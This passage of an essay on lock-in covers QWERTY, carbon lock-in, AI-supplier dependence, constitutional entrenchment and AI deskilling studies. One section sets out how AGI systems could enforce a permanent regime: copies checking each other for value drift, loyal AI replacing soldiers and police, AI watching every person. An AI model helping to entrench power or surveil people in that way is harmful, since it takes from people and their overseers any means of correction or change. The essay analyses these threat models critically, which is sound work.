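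*Network effects* are harder to overcome, because one user's money can't buy what the other users provide. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use it. A railway that converted alone would lose those connections, however much it spent. The whole group can pay to switch, but only if its members move together or trust one another to follow.

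*Complementary equipment* includes everything that works only with the present technology, such as spare parts, software and user training. All of this is for sale, but it often belongs to different owners, and the owner who would gain from a change may not be the one who pays for it.

*Learning by use* takes time as well as money. Arthur thinks petrol cars gained their decisive advantage over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Manufacturers then improved petrol engines for decades. A NASA study concluded in 1970 that a steam system could weigh about the same as an ordinary car's engine and cost no more in fuel. This engineering estimate suggests that steam may have been a real alternative, but steam cars had not had comparable refinement, so nobody could simply buy one that matched the estimate.

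Lock-in is worst when the alternative's *suppliers and skills* have disappeared. A buyer can pay to bring them back if somebody still remembers how to do the work or left good enough records. Otherwise the buyer is paying for a new invention and can't know beforehand what it will cost or whether it will succeed. With the other four sources of lock-in, leaving may be expensive, but the buyer can estimate the cost.

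### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY keyboard is the case economists have argued over most. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) describes how Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that the metal typebars would jam less often. Remington, the arms maker, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and inventors were already building typewriters without typebars. One rival layout, the Ideal, had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

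David attributes the dominance of Remington's QWERTY keyboard to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to that layout from the start. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners trained on the layout employers had. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. By 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars were offering QWERTY too.

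David also thought the wrong layout had won. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard typed so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They also had trouble locating a copy of the Navy report.

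*Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996) describes flaws in the Navy's experiment comparing the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboards. The Navy reported that typists who switched to Dvorak became 75% faster, while those who got extra QWERTY training became only 28% faster. But it measured the Dvorak group from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. The different starting point alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. According to Earle Strong, who later ran his own test, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was in charge of the Navy experiment.

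Strong's test for the US government in the 1950s was more careful. Ten typists practised on Dvorak for four hours a day and took over 25 days to regain their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of similar skill who were also practising. This is strong evidence against retraining experienced typists. But David's claim about the wrong standard depends on which keyboard would be better for a beginner, and the test can't show that because all the typists had learned QWERTY first.

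The early competition between keyboard layouts is a better argument for Liebowitz and Margolis. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and users of layouts other than QWERTY did well in them. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which didn't have a QWERTY keyboard. Most offices buying typewriters had no typists yet, so a clearly better layout had a good chance of being adopted.

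In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) defends David by pointing to three ergonomic studies cited by David's critics, which found Dvorak ahead of QWERTY by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Liebowitz and Margolis call this no clear advantage, but Kay replies that a product with an advantage of that size would normally win unless something blocked it.

The time needed to retrain may be what keeps typists from switching layouts. If retraining takes 100 hours, as Strong's figures imply, a typist would make up that time after about 1,600 hours of typing with a 6.2% gain, or about 4,300 hours with a 2.3% gain. That might take a full-time typist one to three years, but someone who types for an hour a day would need between four and twelve. An employer who paid for the training would lose the benefit whenever the typist changed jobs. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that computer users rarely switch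 layouts even though they can now do so almost for free, but this removes only the cost of a new machine, which was never the main obstacle.

QWERTY may well be hard to leave, but leaving it would gain people very little, so it is a good example of switching costs but not of a disaster. Kay also finds that it solved jamming about as well as its designers could have managed in 1873. That fits the case Arthur considers most common in practice, in which people adopt a technology for sound reasons, and by the time those reasons lapse, too much depends on it for them to switch.

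Laboratory experiments haven't settled how often markets choose badly. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the economists Hossain and Morgan, whose subjects chose between competing platforms in 60 repeated contests and never got stuck on the inferior one. *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (Heggedal, 2012) reports the same pattern, but it disappeared when the experiment paid more for outcomes in which somebody would have done better by choosing differently. This change didn't alter the better platform's advantage, so the subjects' earlier success depended on details that real markets may not share.

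### Power stations and the carbon budget

A poor keyboard layout wastes a little time at worst, but in 2000 Gregory Unruh applied the same reasoning to fossil fuels and called the result *carbon lock-in*. He argued that power stations, vehicles and fuel networks had developed together with the companies, professions and government bodies that depend on them, so each part helps keep the others in place.

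Sunk cost matters much more for power stations than it did for typewriters, because a station can run for 40 years. Its owner will keep it open as long as the price of electricity covers fuel and upkeep. To replace it, a new wind farm therefore has to cost less to build and run than the old station costs to run.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2022 that existing fossil-fuel infrastructure would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life if its owners ran it as they had in the past. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) estimates that the world can emit another 130 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5 °C. The world emitted about 42 billion tonnes in 2025, and at that rate the budget runs out in 2029. For an 83% chance, the budget is only 30 billion tonnes, less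 than one year's emissions. Subtracting eight years of emissions at the 2025 rate from the 660 billion tonnes leaves about 320 billion, which is still more than twice the 130 billion budget and excludes plants built since the 2022 estimate.

These "committed" emissions are what owners are forecast to release if nobody stops them. A government can pay an owner to close a plant early, so the choice to build one can be reversed at a cost. But much of the carbon dioxide the plant has already released will stay in the air for centuries, and a similar payment to the owner cannot remove it.

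### Depending on an AI supplier

Organisations that build on a cloud provider or an AI model face several of the same switching costs. In 2025 an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year. If that rate held, at least 90% of customers would still be with their original provider after ten years. The figure doesn't measure how many are stuck, since satisfied customers stay too, but the inquiry concluded that technical and commercial barriers make switching difficult.

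A program can often send the same request to a different AI model, but a company that has used one model for some time has also adjusted its instructions, checks and working routines to that model's strengths and mistakes. The company learns much of this through use and has to learn it again for each new model. A legal right to take its data elsewhere would help it move its files but not these adjustments. AI that can rewrite software and repeat the checks may reduce this work, in which case dependence on any one model could weaken even as dependence on AI in general grows.

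A trial switch would show more about whether customers could leave a supplier than market shares or switching rates, which record only what customers do. Suppose a company uses one model for 200 tasks and moves 20 of them, chosen at random, to a rival model. Seventeen work straight away and three need two weeks of repairs each. At that rate, moving all 200 would take about 60 weeks of work. If the supplier can withdraw the model with six months' notice, the company needs at least three people who can do the repairs, and it can check now whether it has them.

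A trial like this measures one company's costs but not the wider system its suppliers depend on. Jedlička describes leading AI research as the work of a handful of corporations, backed by banks, venture capital, research organisations and government agencies that consider it vital to national power. This resembles Unruh's account of fossil fuels. If all the suppliers depend on the same few investors, chips or data centres, they could fail together, like the city's options for leaving its payment system when one budget paid for them all.

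### A very long wait

In Arthur's model, once a technology's lead passes the threshold, the lead never falls back below that level. This result assumes that returns rise without limit and that everyone always picks the option with the better payoff. If these assumptions are relaxed, the lead usually does fall back eventually.

*Energy-fed commitment* quantifies such waits with a physical model in which a system falls into one of two valleys and then reinforces the outcome. In one set of simulations, the first shock reversed the outcome 28% of the time, the fifth 3% and the ninth about 0.01%. About 43% of the systems kept their outcome through all twelve shocks, and nearly all the reversals came early. If the reinforcement could grow forever at a steady enough rate, some outcomes would never be reversed.

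With reinforcement capped at 0.2, below the level at which the other valley disappears, the average wait was about 27 shocks. Raising the cap to 0.35 increased the wait to about 350 shocks. The model assumes its reinforcement rule rather than deriving it, and its valleys are only an analogy for markets, so the specific figures don't carry over. The general pattern does, which is that a modest increase in what holds a system in place can make the wait many times longer.

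A shared standard can last a long time even if every firm using it sometimes tries a rival. Suppose ten firms share a standard, and each has an independent 10% chance of trying a rival in any year. If the rival needs at least four firms in the same year to take hold, the average wait is about 78 years. If it needs six, the wait is about 6,800 years. The standard isn't permanent in either case, but a 6,800-year wait is effectively permanent for the people running the firms. If the firms can make a binding agreement to switch together, the delay is the time it takes to negotiate.

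## How institutions become hard to change

The founders of institutions often make them hard to change on purpose, whereas technologies usually become hard to replace without anyone intending it. *Entrenchment* means making a rule or power structure harder to change than ordinary ones. Most constitutions use a mild form of it, and advanced AI might make a far stronger form possible.

### Thresholds, vetoes and forbidden amendments

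The simplest way to make an institution hard to change is to require more than a bare majority. Suppose the views of a parliament's members range evenly from 0 to 100 on some scale, and each member votes for any small move towards their own view. Under simple majority rule, they can shift any policy that isn't at the midpoint. If a change needs two-thirds of the votes, they can't shift a policy between 33 and 67, because neither side of it has enough members. A three-quarters rule widens the protected range to 25–75. These rules protect whatever policy is already in place within the range, so a policy at 35 would survive a two-thirds rule even if 65% of members wanted it higher.

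A constitution can also require several bodies to agree to a change. Political scientists call any person or body whose agreement is needed a *veto player*. If one chamber wants a tax rate of 20% and the other wants 40%, an existing rate of 30% will stay, since any change would be worse for one of them. If both come to want more than 30%, they can agree to raise it. The difficulty of change therefore depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as how many veto players there are.

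Politicians sometimes remove a veto player altogether. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) note that Denmark, Finland and Sweden abolished such bodies, while Australia and Germany kept theirs. They find that a body with a strong veto is more likely to lose it unless its political make-up consistently matches that of the other chamber, so vetoes may last longest where their holders have little reason to use them.

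In the United States, a constitutional amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Supporters first introduced the Equal Rights Amendment for women in 1923, and both houses had passed it by 1972, but too few states approved it by the deadline. Scholars still disagree about how much such thresholds matter. Tsebelis (2025), in *Changing the Rules*, cites a study of 790 constitutions by Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. They found that the formal procedure had no statistically significant effect, and they put more weight on a country's habits of amendment. Tsebelis replies, with evidence from over 100 democracies, that amendments stay rare and minor only where the rules are strict. Even strict rules may not prevent amendments, because parties that agree can meet a high threshold.

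Some constitutions forbid certain amendments. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law of 1949 rules out any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity and democracy, the division of the country into states, or the states' part in making federal laws. Its drafters remembered 1933, when the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by the two-thirds majority that a constitutional amendment required. The article doesn't explicitly protect itself from amendment, though German lawyers generally read it as if it did.

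Even this clause doesn't create an absorbing state. Tsebelis distinguishes amending a constitution from replacing it. Replacement can happen through general agreement, a revolution or a coup, and it doesn't follow the old constitution's rules. The Basic Law itself allows for replacement, since under Article 146 it lapses when a constitution that the German people have freely adopted takes effect.

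### How long constitutions last

Countries often replace their constitutions. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last more than nineteen years. An early draft of that work, *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), counted 736 constitutions since 1789, almost a tenth of them from Haiti and the Dominican Republic. The average lifespan was under ten years in Africa, about 12 in Latin America, 17 in Asia and 32 in Western Europe. These figures are approximate, since the overall average rose from 15 years to 17 in a later version.

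Constitutions tend to last longer if they are easy to amend, are detailed, and let many people take part in adopting them and in politics. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* argues that ease of amendment helps because people who can't adjust a rigid constitution will have to replace it. It also finds that constitutions last longer where courts can review laws, since judges can adapt an old text by reinterpreting it. The American constitution is an exception, since it is short, vague and very hard to amend but has lasted since 1789. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) compares it to Jeanne Calment, who smoked for most of her life and died at 122. These patterns are only correlations, and calm, rich countries may find it easier to keep any constitution. But they suggest that founders who want a constitution to last shouldn't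 simply set the highest threshold they can for amending it.

Thomas Jefferson mocked people who treat constitutions as too sacred to touch, and a long-lived constitution does let past generations constrain the present one. Elkins and colleagues answer that frequent rewriting lets those in power change the basic rules for short-term gain. Citizens also need to agree on what counts as an abuse of power before they can resist it together, and it takes time for them to know a constitution's limits well enough to agree. This is a good argument for stable limits on rulers, but it doesn't establish how hard those limits should be to change.

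A country can change its regime without changing its constitution, or the reverse. In the 2006 data, countries adopted a new constitution in the three years after 29% of large shifts towards democracy, and in the three years before 20% of them. For shifts towards authoritarian rule, the figures were 25% and 13%. When both change, the regime usually changes first. Chile's 1980 constitution, adopted under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, survived the return of democracy with many amendments, and two recent attempts to replace it failed.

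If half of constitutions are replaced within nineteen years, the risk of replacement averages about 3.6% a year. An institution would need a yearly risk about 50,000 times lower to have an even chance of lasting a million years. Stronger thresholds could hardly reduce the risk that much, so anyone who thinks such a lifespan is possible has to explain how an institution could escape the forces that ended earlier ones.

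### What has ended past regimes

Finnveden and colleagues describe four such forces and suggest how a future regime might remove each of them.

| Force | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Germany's defeat in 1945 ended the "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A single world government |
| Ageing and succession | After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy | Rulers who don't age, or AI systems in their place |
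| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | An end to major inventions, or an overwhelming lead |
| Rebellion | Greek colonels seized power in 1967 | Loyal AI systems in the army and police |

The economist Bryan Caplan concentrated on the first two in "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter that asks whether the main totalitarian states were short-lived by nature or whether the world was just lucky. In *What the Future Holds*, his summary of the chapter, he says such states need successors who still believe in the system if they are to last. But they also have to let those successors see the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, and seeing it demoralises them. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

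Caplan concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves the succession problem and any movement towards world government. In a passage that Assadi quotes in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Caplan adds that a totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. It could avoid all change, which is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. His evidence comes from a handful of twentieth-century states, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of how often the mechanism would work.

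Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues also cite, found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because longer lives would help already secure regimes the most. A ruler with an 8% chance each year of losing power and a 2% chance of dying would reign for 10 years on average, and removing the risk of death would extend that to only 12.5. If the yearly chance of losing power were just 0.5%, removing the same risk of death would extend the average reign from 40 years to 200.

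### Storing a goal and enforcing it

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years. Their argument has four parts, and the institution could collapse if any of them fails.

The institution's founders would first need to preserve its goal without loss. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An AGI could spend years discussing the goal with the founders, including how it applies to difficult cases, and the institution could store that AGI and consult it later. If scientists learn to copy human minds into computers, the institution could store copies of the founders' minds.

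Digital records can last because an institution can compare copies and correct errors. If each copy of a record has a 1% chance of corruption between inspections, the chance that most of them are corrupt is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 80 million with nine. This assumes that the errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy all nine copies if they were in the same building. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

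Next, AGI systems would have to carry out the goal. They would replace the officials and soldiers who can turn against a human ruler, but this removes the risk of disloyalty only if the systems have the intended goal. Ensuring that they do is called the *alignment* problem. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of it. The institution would need only human-level AI, and the AI's goals could be close to the founders' own without matching them exactly. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could ban rival systems that worked better.

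The goal would then have to survive experience. A working AGI must keep learning, and what it learns might change what it values. Earlier, MacAskill's imagined regime guarded against this by reloading the original AI to check on later versions. Finnveden and colleagues add further precautions:

- For an important decision, the institution wakes several original copies, gives them the evidence in different orders, and has them discuss their answers.
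- Copies that know less question those that know more, and raise the alarm if the latter seem to have abandoned a basic rule.
- Several systems with slightly different backgrounds vote, so that a random change in one of them has no effect.

Voting doesn't help if an argument changes every copy in the same way. The institution could instead choose a safe, second-best option, and train simpler AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the copies. In the extreme, it could halt all philosophy, and then all technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that these methods would block good reasons for changing a goal along with accidental drift. An institution that used all of them would stay stable by preventing anyone from discovering its mistakes.

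Finally, the institution would have to survive all other threats. The assumption here is that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it didn't control. At the extreme, it could assign an AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough hardware to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of the cited historical range, watching one person would cost about $400 a year after 30 years. The case is less certain for computer security, because a single attack might do more damage in a highly centralised world.

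Natural disasters are a small risk in any one century, but the risk adds up. Ord put the chance that they destroy human civilisation for good at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which comes to 63% over a million years. The argument therefore depends on AI systems being hardier than people. Finnveden and colleagues think they would be, because the main danger from large asteroids and volcanoes is dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and AI systems could run on nuclear power.

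Such an institution might let people change its policies by voting, but if those running it stopped counting the votes, voters would have no other way to change it.

### What is feasible and what is likely

Finnveden and colleagues claim that institutions whose goals can't later be changed are feasible, but they don't claim that anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anyone would want one, and perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough thought.

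They consider the arguments about storage and dominance solid, but are less certain about those on alignment and drift. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

Their confidence also depends on the timescale. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth, and it might encounter aliens or physical events that nobody can predict. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They give at least a 20% probability that this is feasible.

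People could still have several reasons to create such an institution. Countries that want a lasting compromise could build AI systems to enforce it, and a rich society could afford stability without giving up much else. If AI sped up political and technological change enough, leaders might want strong protection to stay safe during their own lifetimes. Once they had paid for the monitoring and enforcement, extending the protection beyond their lifetimes might cost little.

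MacAskill calls this kind of gradual extension *lock-in escape velocity*. In his example in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. Longer periods alone wouldn't make its power permanent. If the government had a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have only a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods, or about 1.3 million years, and no chance of surviving forever. But if it also halved the risk each period, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, it would have an 81% chance of never losing power. A regime can have a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of losing power falls quickly enough from one period to the next.

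### Long lives, finished technology and distant stars

MacAskill also describes changes that could keep power in the same hands even if nobody built an institution to guard a fixed goal. The first is an indefinite lifespan. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Such a regime might still fall apart. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, people care partly about themselves, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. A single ruler who never aged would avoid that problem. Long life would also give rulers more reason to hold on to power, because they would be there to enjoy it. Those who did hand over power might choose successors designed to share their values.

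Another is the end of technological disruption. New inventions have often weakened established rulers, but there may be a limit to what anyone can invent. As a civilisation approached that limit, surprises would become rarer, and AI advisers would help rulers foresee those that remained. Finnveden and colleagues think the effect could start earlier, because a group with an overwhelming lead could survive an invention that favoured its opponents.

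The third is space settlement. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims one can keep it indefinitely. A first-come, first-served rule would leave most of space with the groups that were most powerful at the time of settlement, while an auction would favour the richest. Owners could later sell or give away their stars, but the original division would still influence who ended up with them. The division could come soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that the energy the sun emits in minutes or hours would be enough to send small spacecraft, at close to the speed of light, to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each could carry an AGI and the machines to build an industry on arrival.

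Nobody knows whether defenders would have the advantage in a war between star systems. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone found a better way to attack. MacAskill's argument requires the defenders' advantage to last through every later invention, which is more plausible if technological progress has already ended.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good the future turns out to be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at over 1 in 3. Both figures are personal judgements, not derived from a model of the mechanisms.

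### Competition instead of choice

All this assumes that somebody will be able to decide. Assadi also considers an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming is an earlier example. The first farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. In future, digital minds might copy and modify themselves to work better, and gradually lose any trait or goal that didn't help them compete. Settlers who used every resource to spread might likewise displace other settlers in space.

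Assadi names three things that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or such a strong advantage for defenders that a group could safely ignore its rivals. If nothing else would work, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier remedies have failed. Someone who gives each failure a one-half chance gets a minimum of 12.5%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to be about 80% confident in each remedy.

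Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, show that coordination doesn't always need a government. In the 1970s they divided the fishing area into numbered spots, drew lots for them, and moved along one spot each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the system themselves. But cheating is harder to detect in software than in a fishery. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write code for checking nuclear warheads, and the code had to look honest to experts but let a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Two powers that built an AI system to enforce a treaty would have to rule out tricks like this.

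If one country's economy grew much faster than the rest, it might conquer the others and form a world government. During the industrial revolution, Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. But if that country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach only about 75%. Rivals with the remaining quarter of the world's output and nuclear weapons might be able to resist conquest.

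Continued competition would prevent any single institution from determining the future, but it wouldn't necessarily keep choices open. Assadi notes that once technology stops changing, the most competitive practices could remain dominant indefinitely. People would then be locked into a way of life that nobody had chosen and no group could abandon without falling behind. Assadi's remedies could instead entrench whoever holds power. A world government could end the competition and then refuse to give up power, and a strong defensive advantage would protect a tyrant's territory as well as anyone else's.

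### Does immortality fix values?

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his reply to MacAskill's 2022 book. He argues that immortality guarantees neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but it becomes less useful as people modify it and the systems around it change. He doubts that AGI systems will keep their values neatly separate from everything else they learn. Immortal beings could also keep competing with one another without any of them taking over. The only route to a takeover that he finds remotely adequate is one AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, which he thinks unlikely. He adds that even a ruler of all Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

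These are good objections to the idea that long life is enough, but they are weaker against Finnveden and colleagues' argument, which relies on resetting and checking AI systems as well as storing them. Firms and cities change partly because new people join them, and they can't bring back an exact copy of their founder. The argument also doesn't require one AI to outgrow everyone else, since most of the world's powers could agree to set up the institution together. But Hanson's examples make such an agreement seem less likely to last, because the powers would have to keep wanting it for as long as they could undo it.

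Values might also converge if careful thought eventually leads everyone to similar moral conclusions, and the choice of a starting goal would then matter less. Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about locking in many different values would then be false for institutions that pursue philosophy ambitiously. It would still hold for those that refuse to, so convergence would offer little protection against a regime that had banned the arguments likely to change its values.

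Hanson worries most about the bodies that might be set up to prevent lock-in. In his book, MacAskill favours a long reflection and limits on competition between countries, but Hanson thinks any power strong enough to enforce these could lock in values itself. He accepts that competition may also make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central regulators would do so much faster. If he is right, people have more time to deal with competition than they would to undo a bad regulator. But his guess may not hold for digital minds, which could copy themselves in minutes and might evolve faster than any human government could respond.

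## How habits of thought narrow what people can choose

People can be unable to take an option even when it is legal, affordable and physically possible. For example, the city that automated its benefit payments could still have the right to cancel the contract long after its councillors had stopped imagining that anyone could do the work by hand.

### Preferring what is already there

In 1988 the economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser coined the term *status quo bias* for people's tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. They described a small West German town that had to move because the government wanted to mine the coal under it. Planners offered many layouts for the new site, and the residents chose one very similar to the old town, whose winding streets had developed over centuries without a plan.

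In one set of experiments, students imagined investing an inheritance. Some read that they had received cash, and others that the money was already in one of the investments on offer. More students tended to choose an investment when the money was already in it, even though they read that switching would cost almost nothing.

One reason people may keep what they have is that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Suppose a new street plan would give residents 10 in convenience and cost them 6 in charm. If losses count double, the change is worth 10 − 12 = −2, so they keep the old plan. But if they already lived with the new plan, going back would be worth 6 − 20 = −14, so they would keep the new one. They stay with whichever plan they started with, and an observer could easily mistake this for a settled preference.

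Keeping an existing arrangement is often sensible, because change is disruptive and people know from experience how the arrangement works. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* to distinguish good reasons for keeping things as they are from mere attachment. Someone who thinks a city would be worse with more parks, and also worse with fewer, should be able to explain why the present number is best. If they can't, they may prefer it only because they are used to it.

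People with *adaptive preferences* stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguished this change, which people don't notice in themselves, from a deliberate effort to be content with less. The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in India. Sen concluded that asking people if they are satisfied isn't enough to judge how well they live, and that it is better to look at what they are able to do.

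This reasoning can be abused, since an official could dismiss any inconvenient opinion as an adaptation. An ageing runner who takes up gardening has also adapted, and few people would want to correct that. A fairer test is to make the missing option available for a while and then ask people again.

### Doctors on the days without AI

People can also lose the ability to carry out an option they still want. In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Lenharo describes a group of accountants who had used an automated system that did not involve AI for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

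The best-known evidence about AI comes from four Polish clinics. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. It excluded the first 100 at each clinic after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

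| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths.

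The study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI. Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. The clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried. In a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Zhou points out that the study didn't record how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect what they find.

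In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the original 28.4% to about 34%, but the clinics' detection rate with AI was only 25.3%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were searching less carefully even when the software was on. A comparison with clinics that went through the same suspension without AI could have shown which.

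If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to do their job. They had 28 years' experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less attentive. That would be a different worry, because it would mean that regular practice without AI wasn't enough to prevent the lapse.

### Learning with an assistant

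Randomised trials are better at establishing causes, and several have tested what people can do alone after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials, with 1,222 people in total. In the most careful one, adults worked through 11 problems with fractions, half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for the others. In a similar trial on reading comprehension, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the others answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

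How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the fractions trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder and asking for help again becomes more tempting. This resembles an adaptive preference, although here people lose interest in something they could still do. Participants were paid the same however they performed, so the results may apply less to people who badly want to learn.

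Another trial gave students a reason to learn and got the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Supervisors watched the room, and correct answers earned tickets in a cash lottery. Immediately afterwards, the students took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 63.5%, and the others scored 56.3%. Rule-breaking during the test may explain about a fifth of the gap. A week later, with no rule-breaking, the gap was 3.9 points. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

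Most of the students who used AI in this study asked it to explain things. Only 9% mainly had it do the work for them, and their essays showed no advantage a week later. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found a modest benefit from AI, about a fifth of the usual spread in scores. So it would be wrong to say that AI generally stops people learning.

Harm is more likely when AI does the thing people need to practise. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Hamsa Bastani and others with about 1,000 high-school students. Access to GPT-4 improved their results in maths practice by 48% but lowered their marks by 17% on a later exam taken without it. A version designed to guide students through the problems removed most of the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). Lenharo reports a smaller trial by the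 AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about the task, while those without one scored 67%. The engineers who used AI did especially badly at finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

### When models learn from the people they teach

Habits can also narrow a whole society's ideas. Language models learn from what people write, and people increasingly learn from language models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that this loop could make a population confident in a false belief. The paper uses "lock-in" for a belief that has become dominant and very hard to change, even though people remain free to reject it.

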